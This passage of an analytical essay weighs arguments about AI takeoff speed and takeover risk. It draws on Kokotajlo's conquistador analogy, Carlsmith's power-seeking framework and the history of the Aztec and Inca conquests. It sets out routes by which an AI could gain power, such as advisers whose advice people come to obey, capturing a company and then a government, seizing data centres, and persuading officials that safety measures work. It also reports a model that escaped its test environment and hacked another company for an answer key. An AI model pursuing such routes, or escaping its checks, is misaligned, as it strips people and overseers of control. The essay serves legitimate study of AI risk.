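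Kokotajlo answers the last point with a model in which each project can publish a discovery for everyone to use or hoard it for itself. Suppose nine laboratories make ten discoveries a year each and publish half, while a tenth makes twelve and publishes none. After four years, the nine have published 180 discoveries. Each of them can use those and the 20 it hoarded, for a total of 200. The secretive laboratory can use the same 180 and its own 48, for a total of 228. It is ahead of every competitor, although it made less than an eighth of the world's discoveries.

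But if the nine pooled everything they knew, they would have 360. The leader, though ahead of each one, would then be far behind, so the outcome in this example depends on whether they combine. Kokotajlo doubts they would, because he thinks AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so a coalition would find it harder to share research than to trade or embargo goods. He adds that a successful coalition would count as another project and could gain a decisive advantage of its own. That is true, but most of the world's governments seizing control together would be a very different event from one company doing it.

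Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines the other route, in which the leader simply grows faster. If growth is faster than exponential, an early lead keeps widening until one country produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. Forethought finds fairly convincing the objection that the countries behind can copy technology that the leader worked hard to develop. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort. This is a larger concession to the China Argument than it first appears, because the leader would be the United States or China, which already has a large share of the world's power.

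The weakest part of the argument is its first step, the comparison with "the rest of the world combined". A conqueror would need that much power against opponents who recognised the danger early and acted together, but conquerors rarely face the whole world at once. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* offers Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as examples of men who took over huge regions with far less than a majority of the power in them.

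### Farming, industry and electricity

Gradualists rely on history as much as their opponents do, but they choose different events. Hanson compares the arrival of AI to the beginnings of farming and industry. In work going back to 2000, he divided the human past into periods of roughly steady growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industrialisation. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of more than 250 with farming and about 60 with industry. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

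That is much faster than anything in Christiano's forecast, so a gradualist need not expect slow growth. Hanson uses these transitions to argue that growth can accelerate enormously across a whole economy. No single village of early farmers and no single factory owner ended up ruling the world, because other people copied what worked and traded for what they could not make. In his debates with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that AI would spread in a similar way, through many projects that borrow from one another.

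Two transitions are very little evidence for a rule about the size of the next one. The industrial case also supports a less reassuring conclusion than the one Hanson draws. As Kokotajlo points out, a handful of technologically advanced nations carved up most of the world during the industrial era, and each was prevented from taking the rest mainly by the others. People in colonised countries had little reason to care how many empires there were. Industrialisation is therefore a good precedent for several winners who hold one another in check, but not for gains that everyone shares.

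Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have worked on the economics of AI, also use the Industrial Revolution, but they focus more on why it accelerated growth. In a standard model, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output. If more workers also produce more ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history this created a feedback loop, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could replace human labour would restore it, because companies could build new workers as fast as they could invest in them.

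In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether automation by AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be confident of it. In their account, the growth comes from automating work throughout the economy, which takes chips, power stations, robots and factories as well as software. Besiroglu has compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution an explosion of horsepower. Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, finance and law changed as well, and growth depended on all of them. If AI is similar, a laboratory with the best software would still need the rest of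 the economy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal". Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A summary of the essay dates electric motors to the 1880s and the productivity gains to the 1920s.

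Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and then organisations and laws adapt. In a talk published by O'Reilly, Narayanan explained that the last stage takes longest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks of the delay. The guide also warns against confusing deployment with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both figures predate the AI agents of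 2026, but they show that people can have access to a tool for a long time and hardly use it.

Narayanan therefore expects the effects of AI to take "decades, not months or years", as he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026). He and Kapoor say that even if AI became more capable quickly, this timeline would not change, because the obstacles lie outside the AI and better design cannot remove them.

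Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. In his reply to Christiano, he notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval then take months, so designing one in an hour would make no difference. But he expects a powerful enough AI to get around such obstacles altogether, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles would restrain powerful systems too.

Electrification shows how long millions of owners take to reorganise their businesses when each can refuse or delay. It cannot settle whether a takeover could be sudden, because someone trying to seize power needs only a few organisations to adopt the technology, perhaps an army or a single laboratory, and has no reason to wait for the others. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise that slow adoption is not enough. In the guide, they base their view of safety mainly on a separate claim, that people can keep control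 of AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that keeping control this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledge that a reader can accept what they say about the economy and reject this claim.

In the guide, they also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to fail if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives the same example. The framework is therefore a weak argument against people who predict such a discontinuity, but a much better one against those who infer from impressive test results that AI will soon transform ordinary life.

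### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that gradual change and divided power would not guarantee people's safety. They contend that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through small steps, with no sudden advance in AI and no system that sets out to harm anyone.

The argument depends on why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a ruler cannot enforce an order that officials refuse to carry out. Once AI can do this work better and more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to hand over more of it, and people gradually lose bargaining power. Even if elections continued, citizens who neither earn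 wages nor pay much tax would have less to withhold, and companies run by AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Countries that live on oil money may offer a partial precedent. Many political scientists think their rulers are less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens.

Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that slows down worries about its neighbours. The rivalry that protects the world from a single conqueror therefore also helps keep this process going. Kokotajlo makes a related point about AI systems with conflicting goals, noting that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other. Divided power protects people only if some of those who hold it continue to need or care about them.

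In Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, damage builds up until a shock brings on a collapse. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no collapse, and the economy might grow quickly throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both accounts, observes that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The assumption is harder to defend for Kasirzadeh, because failing power grids and regional wars would also stop data centres and chip factories. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where the factories keep running, but they still have to explain why voters who could reverse the process would let it continue for years. Their answer has to be that each step looks beneficial and that any country that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. That is plausible, though nobody has seen it happen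 on anything like this scale.

This scenario doesn't meet the definition of sudden takeover, because it may take decades and may leave nobody in charge. It could still lead to one, since a society that had already handed its economy, administration and army to AI systems would be much easier to overthrow in a week.

### Economic output as a warning sign

If growth must speed up before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, as Christiano forecasts, people can watch the economic statistics and worry when output starts to double in a few years. Kokotajlo rejects this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the point of no return matters more, and that it could come years before growth picks up, at about the same time, or years afterwards.

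He argues that faster growth and loss of control are both effects of AI capability, but they may require different abilities, and each follows after a different delay. Speeding up the world economy means designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. An AI also has to be cheaper than human workers to replace millions of them, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day to run a single system. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI instead of using it in products they sell. And an AI trying to escape control might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that a small group of worried researchers was paranoid.

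Kokotajlo also describes a case where the economic definition gives the wrong answer. A government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and people soon lose the ability to stop it. Output then doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so Christiano's definition classes the takeoff as slow, even though the outcome was settled before growth accelerated.

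Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet on a graph of world output, 1700 seems to lie on the same trend as the previous centuries. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and world growth sped up dramatically only around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that much of the world had passed the point of no return before the change was visible in economic data.

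A commenter on the essay challenged this with population figures, which are a reasonable substitute for output in a period when average incomes changed little.

| | Growth per year, 1000–1500 | Growth per year, 1500–1700 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% |

Even annual growth of 0.14 percent was fast by earlier standards. A population growing at that rate doubles in 500 years. Had the rate held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the number of people would have grown about 4,000-fold, but common estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50-fold. On these figures, the acceleration was well under way by 1700, and a careful observer could have seen it. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point, saying that the Industrial Revolution now seemed to him weaker support for a long gap between the point of no return and visible growth, though he still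 thought such a gap plausible.

He may have conceded slightly too much. Spain carried out the great conquests of the early sixteenth century, but its own growth hardly changed. The British figures show a clear acceleration, but mostly after Mexico and Peru had fallen. Historians reconstructed these numbers long afterward, so nobody in 1519 could have consulted them. The commenter's point is stronger today, when governments publish growth figures every quarter, but an AI that its owners keep to themselves still cannot show up in those figures.

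Kokotajlo prefers to judge the speed of a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give warning, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, how widely people understand the risk, whether several projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has already become. He also accepts that the share prices of AI companies would be a better signal than world output, since investors try to anticipate profits. These measures are more directly related to the danger than economic growth is, but most have no agreed unit. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether a takeoff had been slow, whereas Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling can be shown to be false.

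## The case that a modest advantage can be enough

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how abruptly AI will become overwhelmingly powerful, but Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it may not need that much power to take over. In his February 2020 essay on the conquistadors, published by AI Impacts, he disputed the belief that an AI would first have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks a takeover could be quick even if AI improved gradually and nobody had technology far ahead of everyone else's.

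The usual reasoning had tied the danger to speed. As Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, explained it, a very fast takeoff would soon give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, so its makers would have to get its values right on the first try. Kokotajlo's argument needs no such speed:

1. In the early sixteenth century Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each took over a huge region, or its main ports, within a few years.
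2. They started with few resources, only somewhat better technology and strategy, little knowledge of the place, and quarrels among themselves.
3. A small force with a modest advantage can therefore sometimes conquer a large region quickly.
4. An AI could have a similar advantage over its opponents.
5. It is therefore less implausible than many people think that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

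Kokotajlo attaches no probability to this conclusion. For a while he said it applied only in times of chaos, because critics attributed much of the Spaniards' success to disease, but he dropped this restriction after reading three histories of the period. Keeping it would have weakened his argument only slightly, since a world that AI was transforming would probably be chaotic too.

### What the conquerors lacked

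Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but far less than their full strength, and Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Kokotajlo compares the expeditions to private groups conquering states, though he acknowledges that claiming to represent a distant king may have made people more willing to listen to Cortés and Pizarro. The AI in the analogy starts with almost no money, machines or soldiers and acquires them by getting people to side with it.

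Kokotajlo argues that better weapons were not enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés. He guesses that they would have lacked the Europeans' experience of strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century.

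Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might gain a comparable advantage from better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and producing propaganda, without needing swarms of microscopic robots. No AI has experience of taking over the world, so he supposes that greater intelligence could substitute for the conquerors' experience. That is a large assumption, because a conqueror has to judge when to give up on a failing plan, and AI agents still did this badly in the research tests of 2026.

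Kokotajlo adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion would be stronger, because they would have won with fewer advantages. This follows only if an AI would share their remaining advantages. If they needed luck or disease to win without superior cunning, the conquests are weaker evidence about AI.

Cortés also invaded knowing little more than rumours of a rich empire. Kokotajlo compares him to an AI that works out that it is in training, hacks its way out and learns about the world as it goes. Part of this has since happened. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a later interview with Kokotajlo, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. The model was only trying to do well on a test, so the incident is evidence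 that AI can escape, but much weaker evidence that it would seek power. Ignorance of the world is also less of a handicap than it seemed in 2020, because today's models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

The conquerors were divided as well. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still conquer everyone else. He asks why no local ruler exploited the Europeans' divisions and suggests that the Europeans were presumably united in the ways that mattered, but this explains very little unless those ways can be identified.

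In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes that separate AI systems might cooperate because they share long-term goals or because each expects to gain from a deal. He also writes that copies of one model are more likely to share goals, though each copy might still seek power for itself, and that systems trained by different companies using different methods are less likely to turn against people together.

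### Advisers who become rulers

Kokotajlo's essay is most instructive on the subject of allies. The conquerors won much of their territory through diplomacy, so he suggests picturing a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. Those with advisers follow the advice because it works, and they win. By then they obey the advisers, who use them to put down anyone who rebels.

In this scenario, an AI can have much more power than its own resources suggest. Even if it owns no weapons, it can direct an army whose commanders trust it, much as Cortés directed tens of thousands of local warriors, more than Spain could ever have sent.

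The last step is the weakest, because Kokotajlo writes only that the advisers "somehow" end up in charge. The Spanish had their own soldiers when they turned on their allies. An adviser without any force depends on people continuing to obey after they realise they are no longer in command. They might obey because ignoring the advice would mean losing to a rival, but that reason disappears once the rival is beaten. The scenario is therefore most plausible if people never notice the change, or if they have already given the AI control of weapons and police.

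Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a version with two stages. AI systems first gain control of the corporation that built or bought them. The corporation then gains control of the United States government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery", without anyone having to defeat the American army.

A reader of the conquistador essay suggested the East India Company's takeover of Bengal as a precedent. The company sent Robert Clive there with instructions to set up a modest trading post and stay out of local politics. Clive instead got the commander of the ruler's army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and the company later acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The case is a good example of a company capturing a state through an insider, although Clive also had troops on the field.

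Even AI that is only human-level could arguably win without relying on a small force. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* contends that such AI could quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources. It compares the AI to a vast, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation through the internet. If AI would win this way, the comparison with the conquistadors would not be relevant, because the AI would no longer be the smaller side. In a recent interview, Kokotajlo also puts less weight on human helpers, since he expects robot armies under superintelligent command to hold the real power eventually.

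### How large a lead would be enough

In 2019, before the conquistador essay, Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion by looking at technological leads. He accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. During the real one, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, in the sense that one ship of the new type could defeat all the old ones together. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and he gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way.

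Christiano objected that, besides its own discoveries, a project needs chips, energy and other companies' technology, which it pays for by selling what it has. A project that kept everything to itself would earn less and fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors already support companies that lose money for years, but he came to see that this would be harder in a booming economy, where a rich backer could soon become relatively poor. He suggested that a government could instead tax the boom and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress sped up.

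Another commenter pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which already control a large share of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés started with less than 1/100,000 of his region's income and population. The population figure looks exaggerated, since 500 men among several million Aztec subjects is nearer 1/10,000, but that is still a tiny share. The answer also shifts the basis of the argument from the size of a technological lead to the conquests.

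Kokotajlo himself found the most serious mistake, which was treating a lead measured in ideas as if it were measured in years. If the leading project has 30 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains ten a year, the lead is three years. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and can catch up in less than four months. The leader would need a lead of 300 ideas to stay three years ahead.

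A project that made all its own discoveries could manage this, because its hoard of ideas would grow faster as research sped up. A project that got 90 percent of its new ideas from public research could not, because its rivals would have those ideas too. Kokotajlo compares the competing projects to two cars with the same strong wind behind them. The leading car may gain a few metres, but its lead in time shrinks.

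He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely a takeoff is shared among projects, the harder it is for any of them to get far enough ahead. He still believes the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. He also thinks a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. But for a smaller project in a gradual takeoff, being ahead is not a promising route to power, and his case depends mainly on small groups gaining control of larger ones.

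### What the conquests can refute

If Kokotajlo describes the conquests correctly, they disprove the claim that a conqueror must start with most of the power. One could still claim that the winning side must have about as much power as its opponents by the end. The conquest of Mexico is consistent with this weaker claim, because Cortés's coalition was roughly as large as the Aztec army at the final assault. But the weaker claim is much less reassuring, because a newcomer can gain that much power by recruiting other people's soldiers.

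The Spanish were also conquering one region rather than the world. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, so the Spanish could lose an expedition and send another. An AI would run in data centres that its opponents might be able to switch off, so it would need to protect them or copy itself elsewhere. The Aztecs also knew almost nothing about the people who were coming, whereas governments have heard years of public argument about AI takeover. However, an AI can make copies of itself far faster than Spain could send ships.

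The cases give no success rate either, and even a low rate would not show that the risk was small. If 30 AI systems each made an independent attempt with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 45 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would respond to the first failure. The calculation also assumes that 30 systems would try.

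### Whether an AI unsure of winning would try

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists five things that affect whether an AI chooses to seek power: how good its best peaceful option is, how much it values the world it would control, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to gain control, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments assume an AI that can take over very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it objects to lying or killing, it can look for a route that avoids them. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough reason to take over. Bostrom imagined an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to be surer that it has made one. Carlsmith replies that the plan looks much worse if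 there is even a 1 percent risk that people will shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

In a simplified version of the choice, let *S* be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, after subtracting for anything it dislikes doing, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *B* the value of its best peaceful option. If *S* is greater than *B* and *B* is greater than *F*, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). With *S* at 100 and *F* at 0, the AI needs a chance above 60 percent if its peaceful option is worth 60, but only above 10 percent if that option is worth 10.

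One problem for Kokotajlo's view is that if a modest advantage is enough, more AI systems are capable of a takeover, but they are less certain of winning and so have less reason to try. Cortés took the gamble partly because his alternatives were poor. His expedition was illegal, and he had destroyed his own ships so that his men could not retreat. An AI that expected its makers to retrain or delete it might also have poor alternatives. One reader told Carlsmith that he expected AI systems to see almost no value in the peaceful options people could offer.

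Matthew Barnett, also replying to Carlsmith, thinks an AI would usually do better by peaceful means. He argues that wars are expensive and risky, that both people and other AI systems would resist, and that an AI could grow rich lawfully by selling its work. He expects any war for world control to have humans and AI systems on both sides. He concedes that his argument does not apply if people voluntarily hand over control. Something close to that happens in Kokotajlo's story about advisers.

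Rivalry might make an AI gamble anyway. The economist James Miller points out that Europeans as a whole could safely have waited, because their power in the Americas was growing, but Cortés wanted to conquer the Aztecs before another European did. A group of AI systems might likewise seize poorly defended data centres to get ahead of other AI systems, even if this started a war with people too soon. If the group had a 30 percent chance of winning now, an 80 percent chance in a year, and no chance once a rival struck first, waiting would be better only if the chance of a rival striking first was below 62.5 percent. Human allies would make an early attack more attractive. If they raised the group's present chance to 50 percent, that threshold would fall to 37.5 percent.

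An early attack is also easier to defeat. Miller notes that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and he thinks people might beat the first AI systems that try. He suggests that an AI that needs helpers might use terror to get them, but might also keep its promises to protect its reputation, as he believes the Spanish did by giving their allies lasting benefits. In Kokotajlo's account, the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of their allies' land. If Kokotajlo is right, the conquest gives people little reason to expect that an AI would treat its helpers well.

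All of this assumes that several AI systems are strong enough to matter and that none is far ahead. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent a single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems that watch it, improve computer security and compete with it. People would depend on those systems, and if the systems joined the AI they were supposed to restrain, or stopped taking instructions, there might be nobody else strong enough to stop them.

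## What decided the Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Kokotajlo's inference from the conquistadors to AI depends on why the conquistadors won. Historians give local allies much more credit than he does, and they disagree about how much disease and weapons mattered.

### What happened

Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 without the governor's permission and marched inland that summer with fifteen horses. In September he fought the people of Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never absorbed, and then made them his allies. In November he entered the Aztecs' island capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma. The following spring another Spanish force, under Pánfilo de Narváez, landed to arrest Cortés. He went to the coast and won over its men, but when he returned the city rose against the Spaniards. On the night of 30 June 1520 they fought their way out, losing between 400 and 600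 men and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Cortés came back with a much larger coalition, and after a siege of nearly three months the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered on 13 August 1521.

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with about 170 men. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, took him prisoner in an ambush and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him in 1533. Later that year they entered the capital, Cusco, helped by peoples the Incas had conquered and by the side that had lost the civil war.

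Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in the Indian Ocean, seized the port of Goa in 1510, lost it within months and recaptured it that same year. In 1511 he took Malacca, on the sea route to China and the spice islands, with about 1,100 men, and in 1515 he secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed. Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's reading of all three cases, objected that Albuquerque mostly captured trading ports. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. That is true, but a fleet can take and hold a port more easily than an army can take an inland empire, because the attackers choose when to arrive and can sail away if they are losing.

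### Who besieged Tenochtitlan

On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners and some 700 foot soldiers, according to a letter quoted in Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Estimates of his local allies vary widely. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives 80,000, while Brokmann's *Impacto militar de la caída de Tenochtitlan* (2021) gives 200,000 to 300,000, beside about 1,500 Spaniards. A thousand Spaniards with 80,000 allies would have made up 1.2 percent of the attackers, and Brokmann's figures put the Spanish share between 0.5 and 0.7 percent.

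Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* describes most of these allies as Aztec subjects, and some came from Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire together. At the end of June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company, and tens of thousands of allies went home. The allies returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

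The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that indigenous people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. This describes August 1521 well, because Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were then better placed to dominate the region than a thousand Spaniards were.

But Spain ended up ruling Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala too, and the size of the coalition cannot explain that. The archaeologist David Carballo partly explains it in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). A dominant city in central Mexico normally taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was starting to govern its American territories directly. The Tlaxcalans therefore expected the alliance to end very differently. In Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Carballo adds that they probably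 saw the Spaniards as one more regional force that could help them get what they wanted. Spain did recognise Tlaxcala as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and in return Tlaxcalan soldiers fought in Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

### Smallpox

Smallpox reached the mainland with Narváez's expedition in April or May 1520. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1994) traces it to Tenochtitlan by September or October, after the city had driven the Spaniards out. An Aztec account reproduced in *Plague Strikes Tenochtitlan* (Fitch 2004) describes people covered in pustules who could not walk, only lie where they slept.

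Nobody knows how many people died in the outbreak. One historian called it mild, while some older accounts say it killed half the population or more. McCaa rejects both views. He thinks the toll was below half but far above anything in Europe at the time, and he declines to choose between a fifth, a quarter and a third. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* puts the deaths in Tenochtitlan at 40 percent and concludes that Cortés could not have won without the epidemic. However, it puts his force, including allies, at perhaps a thousand, which leaves out almost everyone who fought on his side.

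Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much mass death from disease weakens a society. Barnett, who blamed disease for both American conquests, cited estimates that 60 to 90 percent of the Incas had died. Kokotajlo answered that losing 90 percent of its people would make a society about ten times weaker. By his reasoning, if the conquests had seemed to show that a small force could beat a region 10,000 times its size, they would still show that it could beat one 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos. Barnett replied that a civilisation that loses 90 percent of its people more or less stops existing, because its chain of command falls apart. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if 90 percent of the Spanish had just died.

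Another reader quantified the disagreement. In Kokotajlo's view, losing 90 percent of the population cuts a region's power by about 90 percent, while in Barnett's it cuts power by 99.9 percent or more, because the survivors cannot coordinate. A region that began 10,000 times stronger than its invaders would still be 1,000 times stronger on Kokotajlo's assumption, but at most ten times stronger on Barnett's.

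The 90 percent figure is too high for Mexico in 1521, though. It is closer to common estimates of the population decline over the following century, after several more epidemics. McCaa estimates that the Aztecs had lost between a fifth and a third of their people when the siege began, and Cortés's local allies had suffered as well. The epidemic may therefore have barely changed the relative size of the two armies.

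The smallpox epidemic changed who was in command. The emperor Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, died of the disease after reigning for eighty days. McCaa explains that a new Aztec ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. Rulers allied with the Spaniards died too, and Cortés wrote that local lords asked him to choose the successors. The Spaniards, most of whom had caught smallpox as children, gained more authority over their own coalition.

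Barnett was therefore right that disease does political damage that the death toll doesn't measure, and in Mexico this happened at a death rate far below 90 percent. A breakdown in ordinary life can also multiply deaths. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, in which 6 percent of infected people who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 percent in a settlement that refused it. In Mexico in 1520, so many people fell ill at once that often nobody was left to bring food and water. But the Aztec state still functioned, since the Aztecs held their capital through months of street fighting.

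Kokotajlo also pointed out that Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and gained control of Moctezuma before smallpox reached the city. This is good evidence that Cortés's diplomacy did not depend on the epidemic. His military success may have depended on it, because the Spaniards lost the one battle they fought for the city before the disease arrived.

Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as another test. It killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he doubted that small bands of outsiders had taken over whole countries afterward. The comparison is evidence that disease alone was not enough to cause the conquests, but smallpox mostly spared the Spaniards, and Europe had no nearby rival that escaped the plague in the same way.

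In Peru, disease may have weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. StrategyPage attributes the deaths of the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir to smallpox, which left Atahualpa and his half-brother to fight over the succession. Historians still debate whether the illness was smallpox. Kokotajlo points out that civil wars are common without epidemics, so an invader could have found a divided empire anyway.

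Albuquerque had no help from epidemics. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries, and in parts of Africa the Europeans fell ill instead. When the Portuguese tried to occupy the interior of Mozambique in the 1570s, disease and local resistance stopped them, according to Bethencourt and Curto in *Portuguese Oceanic Expansion, 1400-1800*. Europeans could evidently capture a rich port without an epidemic, but Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down large inland empires, both did so soon after one.

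### Horses, steel and ships

Kokotajlo described the Aztecs and the Spaniards as fairly similar on paper, both "medieval, feudal civilizations". Many historians disagree. The historian Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, puts armies in the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, though not necessarily in other fields. He thinks that any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. Most of these were very old, and a Roman legion would have had many of them if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

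Townsend (2019) agrees about the size of the gap. The passage that Townsend singles out as the crux of the book *Fifth Sun* compares the meeting to one between Renaissance Europe and the ancient Sumerians, who built some of the world's first cities. It attributes the gap to a longer history of farming, not to intelligence. People in the Old World had farmed full-time for about 10,000 years and people in the Americas for perhaps 3,000, so the Old World had much longer to accumulate inventions.

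If Devereaux and Townsend are right, the American conquests are poor evidence that a *modest* technological lead is enough. Kokotajlo can still reply that Spanish equipment could be overcome, because the Aztecs killed hundreds of armoured men in a single night. But equipment that helps little on a causeway can give an enormous advantage in open country. By Cortés's count, the Spaniards lost one man in several weeks of fighting after their expulsion from the city. Aztec archers shot six times as fast as Spanish gunners, but their arrows rarely pierced metal armour, and a few horsemen could scatter a crowd of warriors on foot.

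Restall gives weapons a smaller role. SuperSummary's study guide to his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists disease and divisions among indigenous peoples ahead of Spanish arms. Guns had little effect because cannon were hard to move without roads and damp spoiled the powder. The most important weapon was the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than obsidian blades. Restall adds that the Spaniards were fighting far from their families and fields, so they could take risks that the defenders could not.

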